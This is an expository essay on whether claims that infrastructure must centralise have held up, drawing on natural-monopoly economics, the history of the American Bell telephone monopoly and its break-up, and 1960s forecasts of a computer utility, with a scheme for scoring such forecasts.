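# The track record of claims that technology must centralise

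## What a claim of inevitable centralisation says, and how to score it

An infrastructure is centralised when one body, or a small group of bodies, runs it or decides how others may use it. Telephone networks, electricity grids, computing services and government records have become more centralised in some places and periods and less so in others. Engineers, company executives and officials have often argued that centralisation was inevitable because a large system costs less per user than a small one, so a single system would eventually replace the others. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, defended itself with cost studies of this kind, and computer engineers of the 1960s cited Grosch's law, the rule of thumb that a machine at twice the price did four times the work.

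A centralisation claim is a forecast that cost or scale will put an infrastructure under one or a few operators. An inevitability claim is a forecast that an outcome will happen whatever people choose to do. Many speakers make both claims at once, but different evidence counts against each. If a legislature grants one company an exclusive licence and that company becomes the only operator, the forecast of a single operator was correct, but the case doesn't show whether the outcome was inevitable.

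### Technological determinism

Both kinds of claim rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes the organisation of society. Scholars mostly use the phrase as a criticism. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to give it a more useful meaning. He treats determinism as a family of claims that all stress technology's independence from human intentions or its power to shape social life. He discussed the same ideas in a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

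Some of these claims are modest. People can pursue political aims through the design of things, which Dafoe calls technological politics. For example, the straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the inertia a system gains once people have invested money and skill in it, as when American cities spread out around the car. The political theorist Langdon Winner stressed unintended consequences, which leave societies buffeted by one invention after another. More ambitious claims concern long-run trends that seem to owe little to any one person's decisions, such as Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip.

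Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford described technology as a force with its own direction. Later historians and sociologists known as social constructivists replied that close study reveals no such force, only people with interests and ideas, many dead ends, and competing views of what a bicycle should look like.

Dafoe argues that both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale of the question. Researchers tend to see people making choices when they study single decisions, and long-run patterns when they study centuries. He compares them to scientists studying the sea. Those who study wind and thrown stones can explain ripples, but they would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who noticed that the water rises with the moon.

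Dafoe explains the pattern by economic and military competition. A group may ignore a new technology until a rival gains from it, but then it must adopt the technology or lose resources to those who have. His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa regime, which by his account gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns. The policy lasted about two centuries, until an American naval squadron under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Some fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in a government committed to modernisation. Dafoe also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy, and the country kept them until the extra cost became excessive and it adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates that change to the Second World War, though Parliament had legislated for a grid in 1926.

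The British case is the closer of the two to a centralisation claim, and it shows that the mechanism leaves both the outcome and the timing open. Competition favours whatever arrangement gives an advantage, which may or may not be a single national operator, and the pressure can take a very long time to arrive. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although he thinks arguments about national security still influence governments.

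### From falling costs to a single operator

The usual argument for centralisation is more specific than determinism in general. It has four steps:

1. The infrastructure requires a large outlay before it can serve anyone.
2. Average cost therefore falls as the number of users rises.
3. The largest operator can undercut the others and ends up alone.
4. A single operator calls for a single authority, so the technology settles the form of governance as well.

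Economists have precise terms for the first half of this. Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output rises. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than any combination of firms. The formal test of natural monopoly is subadditivity, which means that producing all the output together costs less than producing it in parts. For two firms with outputs q1 and q2 and the same cost function C, the condition is:

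C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

Paul Joskow's survey *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007) sets out the theory with the simple cost function C(q) = F + cq, where F is a fixed cost that does not depend on output and c is the cost of each extra unit. Two firms producing q1 and q2 spend 2F + c(q1 + q2) in total. One firm producing the same output spends F + c(q1 + q2), so it is always cheaper by exactly F.

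Suppose a network costs £900 million a year to maintain, plus £10 for each user. With 10 million users, one operator spends £1,000 million, or £100 a user. Two operators with 5 million users each spend £950 million, or £190 a user. If the market grows to 90 million users, one operator spends £20 a user and two spend £30. Costs are subadditive in both markets, but the penalty for having a second operator has dropped from £90 a user to £10. The test for subadditivity doesn't measure the size of that penalty, and a society might gladly pay £10 a user for a choice of supplier. As Joskow observes, many industries have economies of scale and can still support several firms at little extra cost.

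A growing market can also end a natural monopoly, even if the technology stays the same. In Joskow's example, a firm's cost of producing q is C(q) = 1 + q², so its average cost falls until output reaches 1 and rises after that. At a total output of 1.2, one firm spends 2.44 and two equal firms together spend 2.72, so a single firm is cheaper even though it has passed its most efficient size. At an output of 2, one firm spends 5 and two spend 4. Two firms become cheaper once total output passes the square root of 2, about 1.41.

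Most infrastructure operators supply several services, and economies of scale in each are not enough to justify one supplier of all of them. There must also be a saving from producing them together, known as economies of scope. Two gas companies that lay pipes down the same street waste money whatever their size, but the savings from serving more streets might run out at, say, three million customers. Joskow calls the street-level effect economies of density. It supports one operator per district, and a country could have dozens of those. Joskow also finds surprisingly little empirical work that measures whether the costs of supposed natural monopolies are subadditive.

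Network effects and lock-in can also concentrate a market, even where unit costs do not fall with scale. Network effects make a service more valuable to each user as others join it. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users with a provider they might otherwise leave. Both depend on rules, because a user of a small network loses little if that network must connect with the large ones.

### From the cheapest structure to the actual one

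Subadditive costs mean that a single firm can supply an industry most cheaply, but Joskow notes that they do not by themselves imply that a monopoly will emerge. Forecasting a monopoly also requires premises about entry, law and technology.

Entry depends largely on sunk costs, meaning money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves. In a market with high fixed costs but no sunk ones, where firms can come and go freely, theory predicts a single firm with hardly any power, since a rival would replace it as soon as it charged more than its average cost. In the example above, the operator with 10 million users could not charge more than £100. Real networks have sunk costs because a buried cable has little value for any other purpose. Two firms may both build, then cut prices to the cost of serving one more user until one gives up. The survivor can then charge a monopoly price, because any newcomer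 would expect the same price war. Joskow reports that this happened repeatedly among early electricity distributors, railways, urban transit lines and, later, cable television companies. This pattern is the best historical support for the third step of the argument. However, an established firm sometimes makes more profit by tolerating a small competitor than by driving it out, which leaves the market with more than one operator.

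Laws, like costs, can leave an industry with a single operator. American governments began to control prices and entry on natural-monopoly grounds in the late nineteenth century. They extended those controls for much of the twentieth, including to industries such as trucking and airlines that were not plausibly natural monopolies. When the state keeps competitors out, the presence of only one operator is weak evidence that costs favour having one.

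The premise about technology is easy to overlook, because a cost function describes one technology at one time. When the technology changes, part of an industry can become competitive while the rest remains a monopoly. Regulators have opened long-distance telephone service and electricity generation to competition, but still regulate the local networks and wires that competitors must use.

Costs do not determine how an industry is governed either. Where only one operator survives, a legislature can regulate it directly, a city can auction the franchise for a fixed term, or an independent commission can set its prices. All three have been tried on similar pipe and wire networks.

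### Where the machines sit and who controls them

"Centralisation" can mean two things that often occur separately. Technical centralisation means that data or processing sits in one system or place. Centralisation of control means that one or a few bodies decide how a system is run, wherever its parts sit. Nottingham (2023) warns in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a paper for engineers who design Internet protocols, that remedies for one may do nothing about the other. For example, engineers can remove a single point of failure by spreading a function across many machines, but one company may still own them all. Large cloud providers have redundant equipment, but each generally relies on a single codebase and one set of administrative practices.

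Separation also occurs in federated systems, where separate systems keep their own data and exchange it under common rules. For example, anyone can run an email server, and there is no central one. But the fight against spam has made small servers troublesome to run, and small providers have little recourse when a large one rejects their messages. Many users have therefore handed the job to large companies. In the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses, many local servers answer queries while one body, whose governance involves several groups of stakeholders, coordinates the names.

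Disputes about cost can also hide disputes about control. John Leslie King's technical report *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* reviewed the long argument over whether organisations should pool their computers. King concluded that control was the driving issue, although the participants mostly debated efficiency and effectiveness. A forecast about "centralised computing" therefore needs a note saying which kind of centralisation the speaker meant. For example, a prediction that one company will be in charge can come true even if everyone's data never sits in one building.

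### How to score a claim

Most centralisation claims appear in speeches, reports to legislatures and company plans, and few can be checked as stated. Scoring one requires recording who made it and when, the measure that would show it to be true, the deadline, the result, and whether law or policy produced that result. The speaker matters because people who forecast a single operator have often expected to be that operator.

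*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) offers a tested model for scoring such claims. Mullins and colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, kept those with a clear time frame and specific enough language, and could verify the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. They also recorded partial success and rated how much interpretation each verdict required.

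Scoring centralisation claims also requires separating out the outcomes that the state brought about. Suppose an engineer says in 1980 that one operator will carry 90% of a country's data traffic by 2000. The 30% margin runs from 1994 to 2006, and the possible results score as follows.

| Situation within the margin | Score |
|---|---|
| One operator carries 92%, and others were free to enter | Held |
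| One operator carries 60%, and others were free to enter | Held in part |
| One operator carries 92% under an exclusive licence | Held because of law |
| Four operators carry about a quarter each | Failed |

"Held in part" also fits a forecast that came true for only one layer of an infrastructure, or for the location of machines but not for control over them. "Held because of law" requires evidence that the law caused the centralisation. The best evidence is a comparison with the market before the law, the market after its repeal, or the same technology in a country with different rules. Without such a comparison, the score is a judgement, and some of these judgements are close.

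Law can also end a monopoly that costs might have sustained. If a court breaks one up, the forecast of one operator has failed, and so has any claim that the outcome was inevitable, but the underlying cost argument may still be sound. Claims without a date are harder to score. The fairest deadline is the one implied by the decision the speaker was defending, such as the life of a proposed investment. If there is none, the result should state the year it applies to, since a monopoly that existed in 1950 may have gone by 1990.

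### The general record of technology forecasts

Scores for centralisation claims are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate technology forecasts usually are. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself.

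A later set of forecasts did about as well. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that came true to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts passed. Cheap, high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best rated, and months-long human hibernation was among the worst.

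About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already becoming more capable and less expensive in 1967, along trends steady enough to extrapolate. Mullins also found that forecasts from trend analysis were more accurate than those from expert opinion, but economic forecasts were the least accurate of any domain in her results.

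Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) rejected the charitable reading that they meant only that each item was fairly likely. They had put 25 less likely items in a separate list, with odds that implied more than 83% confidence in each of the main hundred. He also noted that it is hard to judge how difficult the forecasts were, because no one polled other experts in 1967, and that vague wording left the judges plenty of room to disagree.

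The 80% figure does not favour centralisation claims, even though most of them concern computing and communication, because the successful forecasts were about what machines would do and how cheaply. Kahn and Wiener's forecast about business computers was correct whether firms owned the machines or rented time on someone else's. A centralisation claim adds a forecast about ownership and control, which belongs with the social effects that Wise found harder to predict. A forecast that an infrastructure will stay in many hands should not be presumed more likely to be right either, because in Wise's sample, predictions that things would stay as they were proved no more accurate than predictions of change.

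## The American telephone monopoly, 1907 to the present

In 1907, when rival companies owned about half of the country's telephones, Theodore Vail, the president of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), began to argue for a single national telephone system. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century, until an antitrust settlement broke the system up in 1984. Vail's claim is easier to check than most because there is evidence from before, during and after the monopoly.

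### Vail's case for one system

Vail made his case in AT&T's annual reports, which the company sent to thousands of newspapers as well as to its shareholders. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) shows that Vail meant every telephone user should be able to call every other, whereas the phrase now usually means affordable access for every household. At the time, Bell and its competitors did not connect their networks, so a town with two telephone companies had two groups of subscribers who couldn't call each other.

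The argument started from network effects. A telephone with no connection at the other end was, Vail wrote, "one of the most useless things in the world", and its value grew with the number of connections. Rival networks therefore made the service worse for everybody. A shop had to pay for two telephones or lose touch with some of its customers. People also sometimes need to reach someone they never expected to call, which only a complete network allows.

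Vail then claimed that only one company could run a complete network, because separate companies would build incompatible equipment and coordinate badly. Regulators were beginning to demand instead that the rivals exchange calls. Vail objected that small companies would then profit from connections that Bell had paid for, and likened this to confiscation.

Cost played a smaller part. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* recounts the 1910 report's complaint that rival exchanges would duplicate wires, conduits and switchboards to pursue the same customers. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, quotes a passage from the report promising better service at less cost than either competition or a government-owned monopoly could permanently provide. In return for the monopoly, Vail accepted public regulation of prices and service. He did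 not say when the single system would arrive, and his own company was the obvious candidate to run it.

Network effects alone don't justify Vail's conclusion that one company should run the telephone network, because several companies can form one connected network if the law requires them to exchange calls. Vail also needed the claim about coordination.

### The competition he wanted to end

Bell's key patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Until then the company had concentrated on cities. In 1895, all 72 cities with more than 50,000 people had a telephone exchange, but only 259 of the 7,710 incorporated places with fewer than 2,500 people did (Mueller, 1994, *Universal service in telephone history*). Independent companies started in the neglected towns and then moved into Bell's territory.

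Thierer (1994) reports in *Unnatural Monopoly* that the number of telephones per 1,000 Americans rose from 4.8 in 1895 to 82 in 1910, that the independents had 51% of the business by 1907, and that Bell's average return on investment fell from 46% in the late nineteenth century to 8% in 1906.

Customers put up with two networks when the second let them reach enough new people. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, it could subscribe to both networks for $94 and reach 21,000. Customers could also leave a company that raised its prices. In Paducah, Kentucky, almost all the retail merchants ordered their Bell telephones removed after a rate increase in 1911, and Bell lost 700 subscribers in two months.

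Large business users liked competition between telephone companies least. The Merchants Association of New York told the city in 1905 that a second company would mean "either half service or a double price". New York never got a competing exchange, and Mueller finds that Bell's monopoly there weakened independent telephone companies for 50 to 100 miles around.

Bell's long-distance network mattered less than Vail implied, because few subscribers made frequent long-distance calls. The independent company in Los Angeles had no interstate lines and for most of its existence could not reach San Francisco, yet it kept about half of the city's subscribers for years.

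The evidence on cost also contradicted him. Thierer quotes the economist J. Maurice Clark, who wrote in 1923 that telephone companies "show no signs of economy with increased size, but rather the opposite". This was because operators at the time made each connection by hand, and an exchange with n subscribers had to be able to make n(n−1)/2 different connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and 499,500 for 1,000. A larger exchange could therefore cost more per subscriber than a small one.

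### How the rivals disappeared

Bell set out to divide the independent telephone companies. From 1908 it offered to connect many of them to its network if they did not compete with it directly, including some that had already beaten it in their own towns. Each company that accepted left a gap in the independents' long-distance routes. After Bell bought the exchange in Auburn, New York, and signed up others along the route, the independent in Utica lost its link to those around Albany.

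Bell also bought competitors, and by 1913 it faced a federal antitrust suit and calls for government ownership. In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president responded with a letter to the Justice Department, known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing independents, and to open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges more than 50 miles away.

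The offer of connections had almost no effect. About 95% of calls covered less than 50 miles. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the usual charge, and Bell's customers still could not call the independent's customers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent took up the offer. The halt to purchases mattered more, since it preserved competition in 1,864 communities, 13% of those with an exchange.

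The restriction on AT&T's mergers did not last. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* describes how the Attorney General let AT&T resume merging local exchanges in 1914. From 1917 AT&T could buy competing independents if it sold as many telephones to other independents as it acquired. Companies then swapped territories, which left each with roughly as many telephones as before and no local competitor. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 ended the restriction by exempting telephone mergers that federal regulators had approved from antitrust law.

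Thierer, writing in the libertarian *Cato Journal*, attributes the monopoly to government officials who would not allow competition. State commissions refused to let companies build lines where another company already provided service. The federal government controlled the telephone network from August 1918 to August 1919, and raised long-distance rates by 20% in less than six months.

Mueller's evidence suggests that customers and the owners of independent companies also had a large part in creating the monopoly. In Buffalo, New York, Bell had almost three times as many subscribers as the independent company by 1916, and the independent was still losing ground because users preferred the larger network. Its president, Burt Hubbell, had been one of the ablest defenders of competition, but he asked the Attorney General to approve a consolidation. Many other independents wanted to sell, and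 voters often supported unification by large majorities. But state bills to permit mergers or ban competition failed in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio between 1909 and 1911, and the governor of Nebraska vetoed another.

Compulsory interconnection might have removed the main reason to merge. Several state commissions ordered it, but the supreme courts of Indiana and California ruled against it, while Wisconsin's upheld it in 1916. Without interconnection, users had good reason to join the larger network. This network effect drove much of the consolidation in cities such as Buffalo, but only because the law let companies refuse to connect each other's calls. Officials then approved the mergers and kept newcomers out. The cost of building and running the network explains less of the outcome than either the network effect or the officials' decisions.

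In 1907, AT&T's competitors owned half of the telephones. Twenty years later, the company's president, Walter S. Gifford (1927), told state regulators in a speech that the business was "from its very nature carried on without competition in the usual sense".

### Microwave, Carterfone and MCI

The cost of running wire along a whole route helped protect Bell's long-distance monopoly. After the Second World War, engineers developed microwave transmission, which carries calls by radio between towers some 30 miles apart. A new company then needed only the towers and permission to use the frequencies. In 1959 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had regulated telephones since 1934, allowed businesses to build microwave links for their own use.

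Microwave transmission made competition with AT&T affordable, but competitors still needed legal permission. In 1963 a small company called Microwave Communications Inc. (MCI) applied to sell private lines between Chicago and St Louis. AT&T opposed the application, and the FCC approved it only in 1969, by four votes to three. In the mid-1970s MCI also began to sell ordinary dialled long-distance calls. The FCC tried to stop this service, but a federal appeals court overruled it in 1977.

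Bell also banned customers from connecting any device it had not supplied, on the grounds that outside equipment might damage the network. Thomas Carter, a Texan, sold the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban and told Bell to accept equipment that did no harm. The FCC later set technical standards for attachments, and other firms' telephones, answering machines and modems worked on the network without damaging it. This was evidence that, at least for equipment, shared rules could achieve the coordination that Vail had said required a single company.

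The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of using its local monopolies to obstruct competitors in long distance and equipment. The two sides reached a settlement in January 1982, which took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses and gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms known as the Baby Bells. These firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their customers and could not sell long-distance service themselves. Beresteanu explains in *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry* that the aim was to separate the markets that were natural monopolies from those that could benefit from competition.

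### Was Bell a natural monopoly?

Economists disagreed over whether this division made sense. They had to find out whether Bell's costs were subadditive, meaning that one firm could produce the total output more cheaply than several could.

Evans and Heckman published the best-known test of whether Bell was a natural monopoly, *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (1984), which grew out of work commissioned by the Justice Department. They used 31 annual observations, from 1947 to 1977, covering Bell's total cost, its output of local and long-distance calls, the prices it paid for capital, labour and materials, and an index of technological change. They fitted a translog cost function to these data, in which the logarithm of cost depends on the logarithms of the other variables, their squares and their products. They concluded that two smaller firms could have produced the same output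 for less, and that Bell was therefore not a natural monopoly.

Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same translog form and, by their account, the same data. They used goal programming to estimate a frontier, which is roughly the lowest cost that the data suggest was achievable, whereas an ordinary regression estimates typical costs. They found that a single firm was cheaper in all 20 years they tested.

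They also showed how much the original estimates depended on assumptions. The full function had 32 coefficients, one more than the number of observations. Evans and Heckman used economic theory to reduce them to 21. Like other researchers, they imposed the theory's restrictions even though their own tests had rejected some of them. However, Charnes and colleagues' method couldn't test statistical significance, so it couldn't show whether the saving from having a single firm was larger than the likely error.

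Evans and Heckman (1988), in *Rejoinder—Natural Monopoly and the Bell System*, denied that anyone had reversed their result. They said that Charnes and colleagues had used different data and estimated a different cost function, and that regression and goal programming gave similar answers when applied to the same data and similar functions. The exchange therefore doesn't show that the choice of method determines whether the Bell System appears to be a natural monopoly.

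The choice of functional form had a larger effect. In 1990 the economist Lars-Hendrik Röller analysed the Bell data with a different function, the CES-quadratic, which behaves better when a firm produces very little of a service. He found the data consistent with natural monopoly. *The Cost Structure of Australian Telecommunications* (Bloch, Madden and colleagues, 2001) lists three further sets of Bell estimates that agree with Röller and Charnes, all made with functions other than the standard translog. But all these studies relied on essentially the same short run of annual figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

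A simplified translog with one output shows why the form matters so much. Measure output q as a share of the sample average, and suppose that:

ln C = ln q + k(ln q)²

If k is 0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other, the two versions give costs within about 1% of each other for outputs between 0.8 and 1.25, and ordinary noise in the data could easily hide the difference. For a firm one-hundredth of the average size, the version with k = 0.1 makes cost per unit about eight times the average firm's, so breaking up the large firm looks ruinous. The version with k = −0.1 makes it about an eighth, so a breakup looks likely to save money. Nobody had observed such a small firm, so the answer comes from the shape of the curve.

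Testing a break-up involves similar guesswork. Beresteanu proves that, without assuming a functional form, subadditivity can be tested only at outputs at least twice the smallest in the data, because splitting any lower output creates a firm smaller than any on record. Economies of scope are harder still to test, because this requires data on firms that sell only local calls or only long-distance calls, and Bell always sold both. Evans and Heckman made their test more cautious by limiting it to hypothetical firms within the range of Bell's own history, but they still had to estimate 21 coefficients from 31 years of data. Bloch and colleagues add that several of these studies, including those on both sides of the 1988 dispute, produced implausibly large coefficients on the squared output terms.

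Later researchers turned to data on many local companies, which offer real variation in size:

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and Ying (1992) | 58 local companies, 1976–1983 | Not subadditive |
| Wilson and Zhou (2001) | 66 local companies, 1988–1995 | Subadditive |
| Sung and Gort (2000) | US local telephone companies | Marked economies of scale only in small firms |

Shin and Ying concluded that AT&T was unlikely to have been a natural monopoly, but Wilson and Zhou thought local markets were natural monopolies. Sung and Gort (2000), in *Economies of Scale and Natural Monopoly in the U.S. Local Telephone Industry*, found that most firms were already on the fairly flat part of the cost curve. On that evidence, merging two large local companies would save little, even if a small town could support only one company.

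Together, the studies give little support to the idea that one company had to serve the whole country because of cost, but they don't rule it out. The Bell data contain 31 annual observations, too few to settle the question.

### After the break-up

Long-distance competition lasted. By the FCC's figures, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to under half in 1996. MCI and Sprint built national fibre-optic networks alongside AT&T's, so the country had at least three, when under the natural-monopoly argument there should have been only one. The average price of a long-distance minute fell by more than half between 1984 and 2000. Competition caused only part of that drop, because the FCC was also cutting the charges that long-distance companies paid to local ones, from about 17 cents a minute in 1984 to a few cents by 2000.

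The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed the Baby Bells into long distance if they could persuade the FCC that they had opened their local networks to competitors. SBC, one of the seven Baby Bells, soon bought two of the others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. In 2006 it bought a third, BellSouth. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX and then with GTE, the largest independent, and became Verizon, which bought MCI in 2006. The two leading long-distance companies of the 1990s now belonged to local companies, and long distance soon disappeared as a separate product for most households.

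Two of the old system's descendants are large again, but neither is a national monopoly. Both face competitors that Vail could not have anticipated, mainly mobile networks and cable companies, which sell telephone and internet service over wires built for television. About three-quarters of American adults now live in homes with no landline.

Mobile service is the most concentrated national market of the three. The FCC first planned to license one cellular system in each city, but in 1981 it decided to license two. Later spectrum auctions let in more companies, and about six had national networks in the early 2000s. Mergers reduced these to four. The Justice Department stopped AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011, but in 2020 T-Mobile bought Sprint, which left three.

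In mid-2025 Verizon reported about 146 million mobile connections, T-Mobile about 133 million and AT&T about 119 million. Boost Mobile, which regulators had hoped would become a fourth network, had about 7 million. In August 2025 its owner, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and to rely on AT&T's network. In the same month T-Mobile bought most of UScellular, a large regional operator.

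American households often have only one or two companies with a broadband line to their building, and that number matters more to them than the companies' national shares. Comcast and Charter each had about 30 million internet customers in mid-2025, together roughly half of the national total, but they mostly serve different places. In May 2025 Charter agreed to buy Cox, another large cable company, and in January 2026 Verizon completed its purchase of Frontier, much of whose network Verizon had once owned and sold. Mobile networks have given some households another option. By mid-2025, T-Mobile and Verizon together had more than 12 million home internet customers on their mobile networks.

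### Vail among the telephone forecasters

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected predictions of the telephone's effects, made between 1876 and the Second World War, from the writings of inventors, journalists, historians and others, and compared them with what had happened. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which later applied his method to predictions about the Internet, reports that he judged some of the telephone forecasts to have been done well and others badly, and found it hard to identify what set the better forecasters apart.

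He did find that the best forecasts considered the technology and the market together, but few forecasters did any market analysis. Most wrote about what the telephone could do, how people might use it and what the side effects might be. People who built the system made comparatively good forecasts. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, described central exchanges linked between cities in 1878, when most telephones ran on private lines between two points. Some of the worst forecasts, such as the idea that the telephone would defeat crime, came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or the police.

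American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* reports that William Orton, the president of Western Union, refused to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876 because he saw no use for an electrical toy. Orton knew more than almost anyone about sending messages by wire, but he judged the telephone by the telegraph business he already had. Pool warned against being too hard on such people, since explaining the past is nearly as difficult as predicting the future.

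Vail's forecast meets Pool's standard better than most. He understood the equipment, and he saw earlier than most of his contemporaries why customers disliked divided networks. He also ran the company that bought the rivals and negotiated with the regulators, which gave him power over the result. Because his forecast was partly a business plan, its success is weaker evidence of foresight than the success of a bystander's forecast would have been.

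### Scoring the claim

Vail set no deadline, so each score below applies to a particular year. The year 1970 is the most favourable to the monopoly, because MCI had won approval by then but had not yet opened its service.

| Claim | Year | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long-distance company | 1970 | AT&T carried nearly all calls | Held because of law |
| One long-distance company | 1996 | AT&T had under half of revenue | Failed |
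| One local company in each place | 1913 | True in 87% of communities with an exchange | Held in part |
| One local company in each place | 1970 | True almost everywhere | Held because of law |
| One local company in each place | 2026 | Many homes can choose a telephone or cable company | Held in part |
| One mobile operator | 2026 | Three national networks | Failed |
| A few mobile operators | 2026 | Three national networks | Held |

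The long-distance scores are based on what happened after the rules changed. Competitors entered as soon as the law allowed, and AT&T lost half the market within about a dozen years of the break-up. Early entrants could undercut AT&T without being more efficient, because its regulated long-distance prices had included a subsidy for local service. But the subsidy can't explain why three fibre networks survived through the 1990s, after regulators had removed much of it.

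Local service comes closest to proving the cost argument right. Even in 1913, after nearly two decades of competition, most places with an exchange had only one telephone company, and many were probably too small to support two. The law explains the rest of the 1970 result, since regulators approved mergers in the cities where two companies had survived and then kept new competitors out. The case is close, and someone who gave more weight to Buffalo, where users were drifting to the larger network anyway, could fairly judge that the claim held.

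Vail made no claim about mobile telephones, so the mobile scores are based on extending his reasoning to them. The prediction of a single operator was wrong, though it would have been right in the first years of cellular service if the FCC had kept to its original plan of one system per city. The prediction of a few operators was right. High fixed costs for towers and spectrum favour large companies, but governments also decide how much spectrum to license and which mergers to allow. The 2011 decision kept a fourth national network in business for nine more years.

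## The computer utility of the 1960s

In the 1960s, several American academics, officials and companies predicted that people would soon buy computing as they bought electricity, from large central machines that somebody else owned and ran. They called the supplier a computer utility or an information utility. They took the Bell System as one model, and some expected the new industry to end up with a similar structure.

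A technique called time-sharing made the idea plausible. Until then, computers had worked through jobs in batches, so a programmer handed in a job and waited for the result. A time-shared computer switched among many users' programs so quickly that each person at a terminal seemed to have the machine to themselves. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* dates the first demonstration, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to November 1961.

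### What the forecasters said

John McCarthy, a computer scientist who had circulated a memo on time-sharing at MIT, described the idea in a 1961 speech for the institute's centenary. He said that if computers of the kind he advocated became the computers of the future, computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was.

Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article in the *Atlantic*, compared computing with electricity in more detail. By his figures, three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions on a large computer. An electricity company could sell power in tiny amounts at no extra cost, but supervising many small users could multiply the cost of computing several times. He expected better machines to solve that problem.

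Greenberger, who taught at MIT's management school, thought the case for a monopoly rested on software. Electricity companies needed regulation partly because rival networks of wires would be wasteful, but a computer utility could use existing telephone lines. It would still have to write very large programs to run the service, and these might be useless on any other machine. Duplicating that effort might "tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly", although he also thought competition would encourage imagination and hard work. If private companies ran the industry, "one or two firms of giant proportions" would probably dominate it. He gave a date only for the spread of the service, which he thought might, barring unforeseen obstacles, be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964.

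The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* in 1966. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits him with predicting online services that customers could expand at will and that would seem unlimited. He allowed for public, private, government and community utilities, so his forecast did not depend on a single operator. The article gives no date by which he expected it to come true.

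Manley Irwin of the FCC wrote in 1966 that data centres were expected to sell computing power to the general public within a decade. In *The Manager and the Moron* (1967), the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant. He made an exception for institutions with extraordinary needs, such as MIT. General Electric, which sold time-sharing services and the computers to run them, expected in-house computers to become as rare as company-owned power plants "within a couple of decades".

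McCarthy separated two claims that these forecasts tended to combine, that the computer utility was inevitable and that it would be a monopoly. In a paper for a 1970 conference, McCarthy (1972) called a home information system "probably inevitable" once it became cheap enough to be profitable, unless the law forbade it. But he also wrote that time-sharing "is not a natural monopoly". Many users could share one telephone line, which made communication cheap enough for firms to compete nationwide. He thought exclusive ownership of programs or files was a greater threat to competition, and proposed separating ownership of programs from ownership of the computers they ran on.

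### Grosch's law

The cost argument for large machines came from Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist. He recalled in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that he first plotted it on scrap graph paper in 1949 or 1950. His data points included log tables, desk calculators and punched-card machines, and for the one-off computers the prices were "the wildest kind of guesswork". He published the rule in 1953. Shape of Code's blog post *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* quotes him as saying that economy grows only as the square root of speed, so to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, a machine must do it a hundred times as fast.

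The better-known version follows in two steps. If S is speed and C is cost, the work done per dollar is S/C, and Grosch's rule makes S/C proportional to √S. It follows that C is proportional to √S, or:

S = kC²

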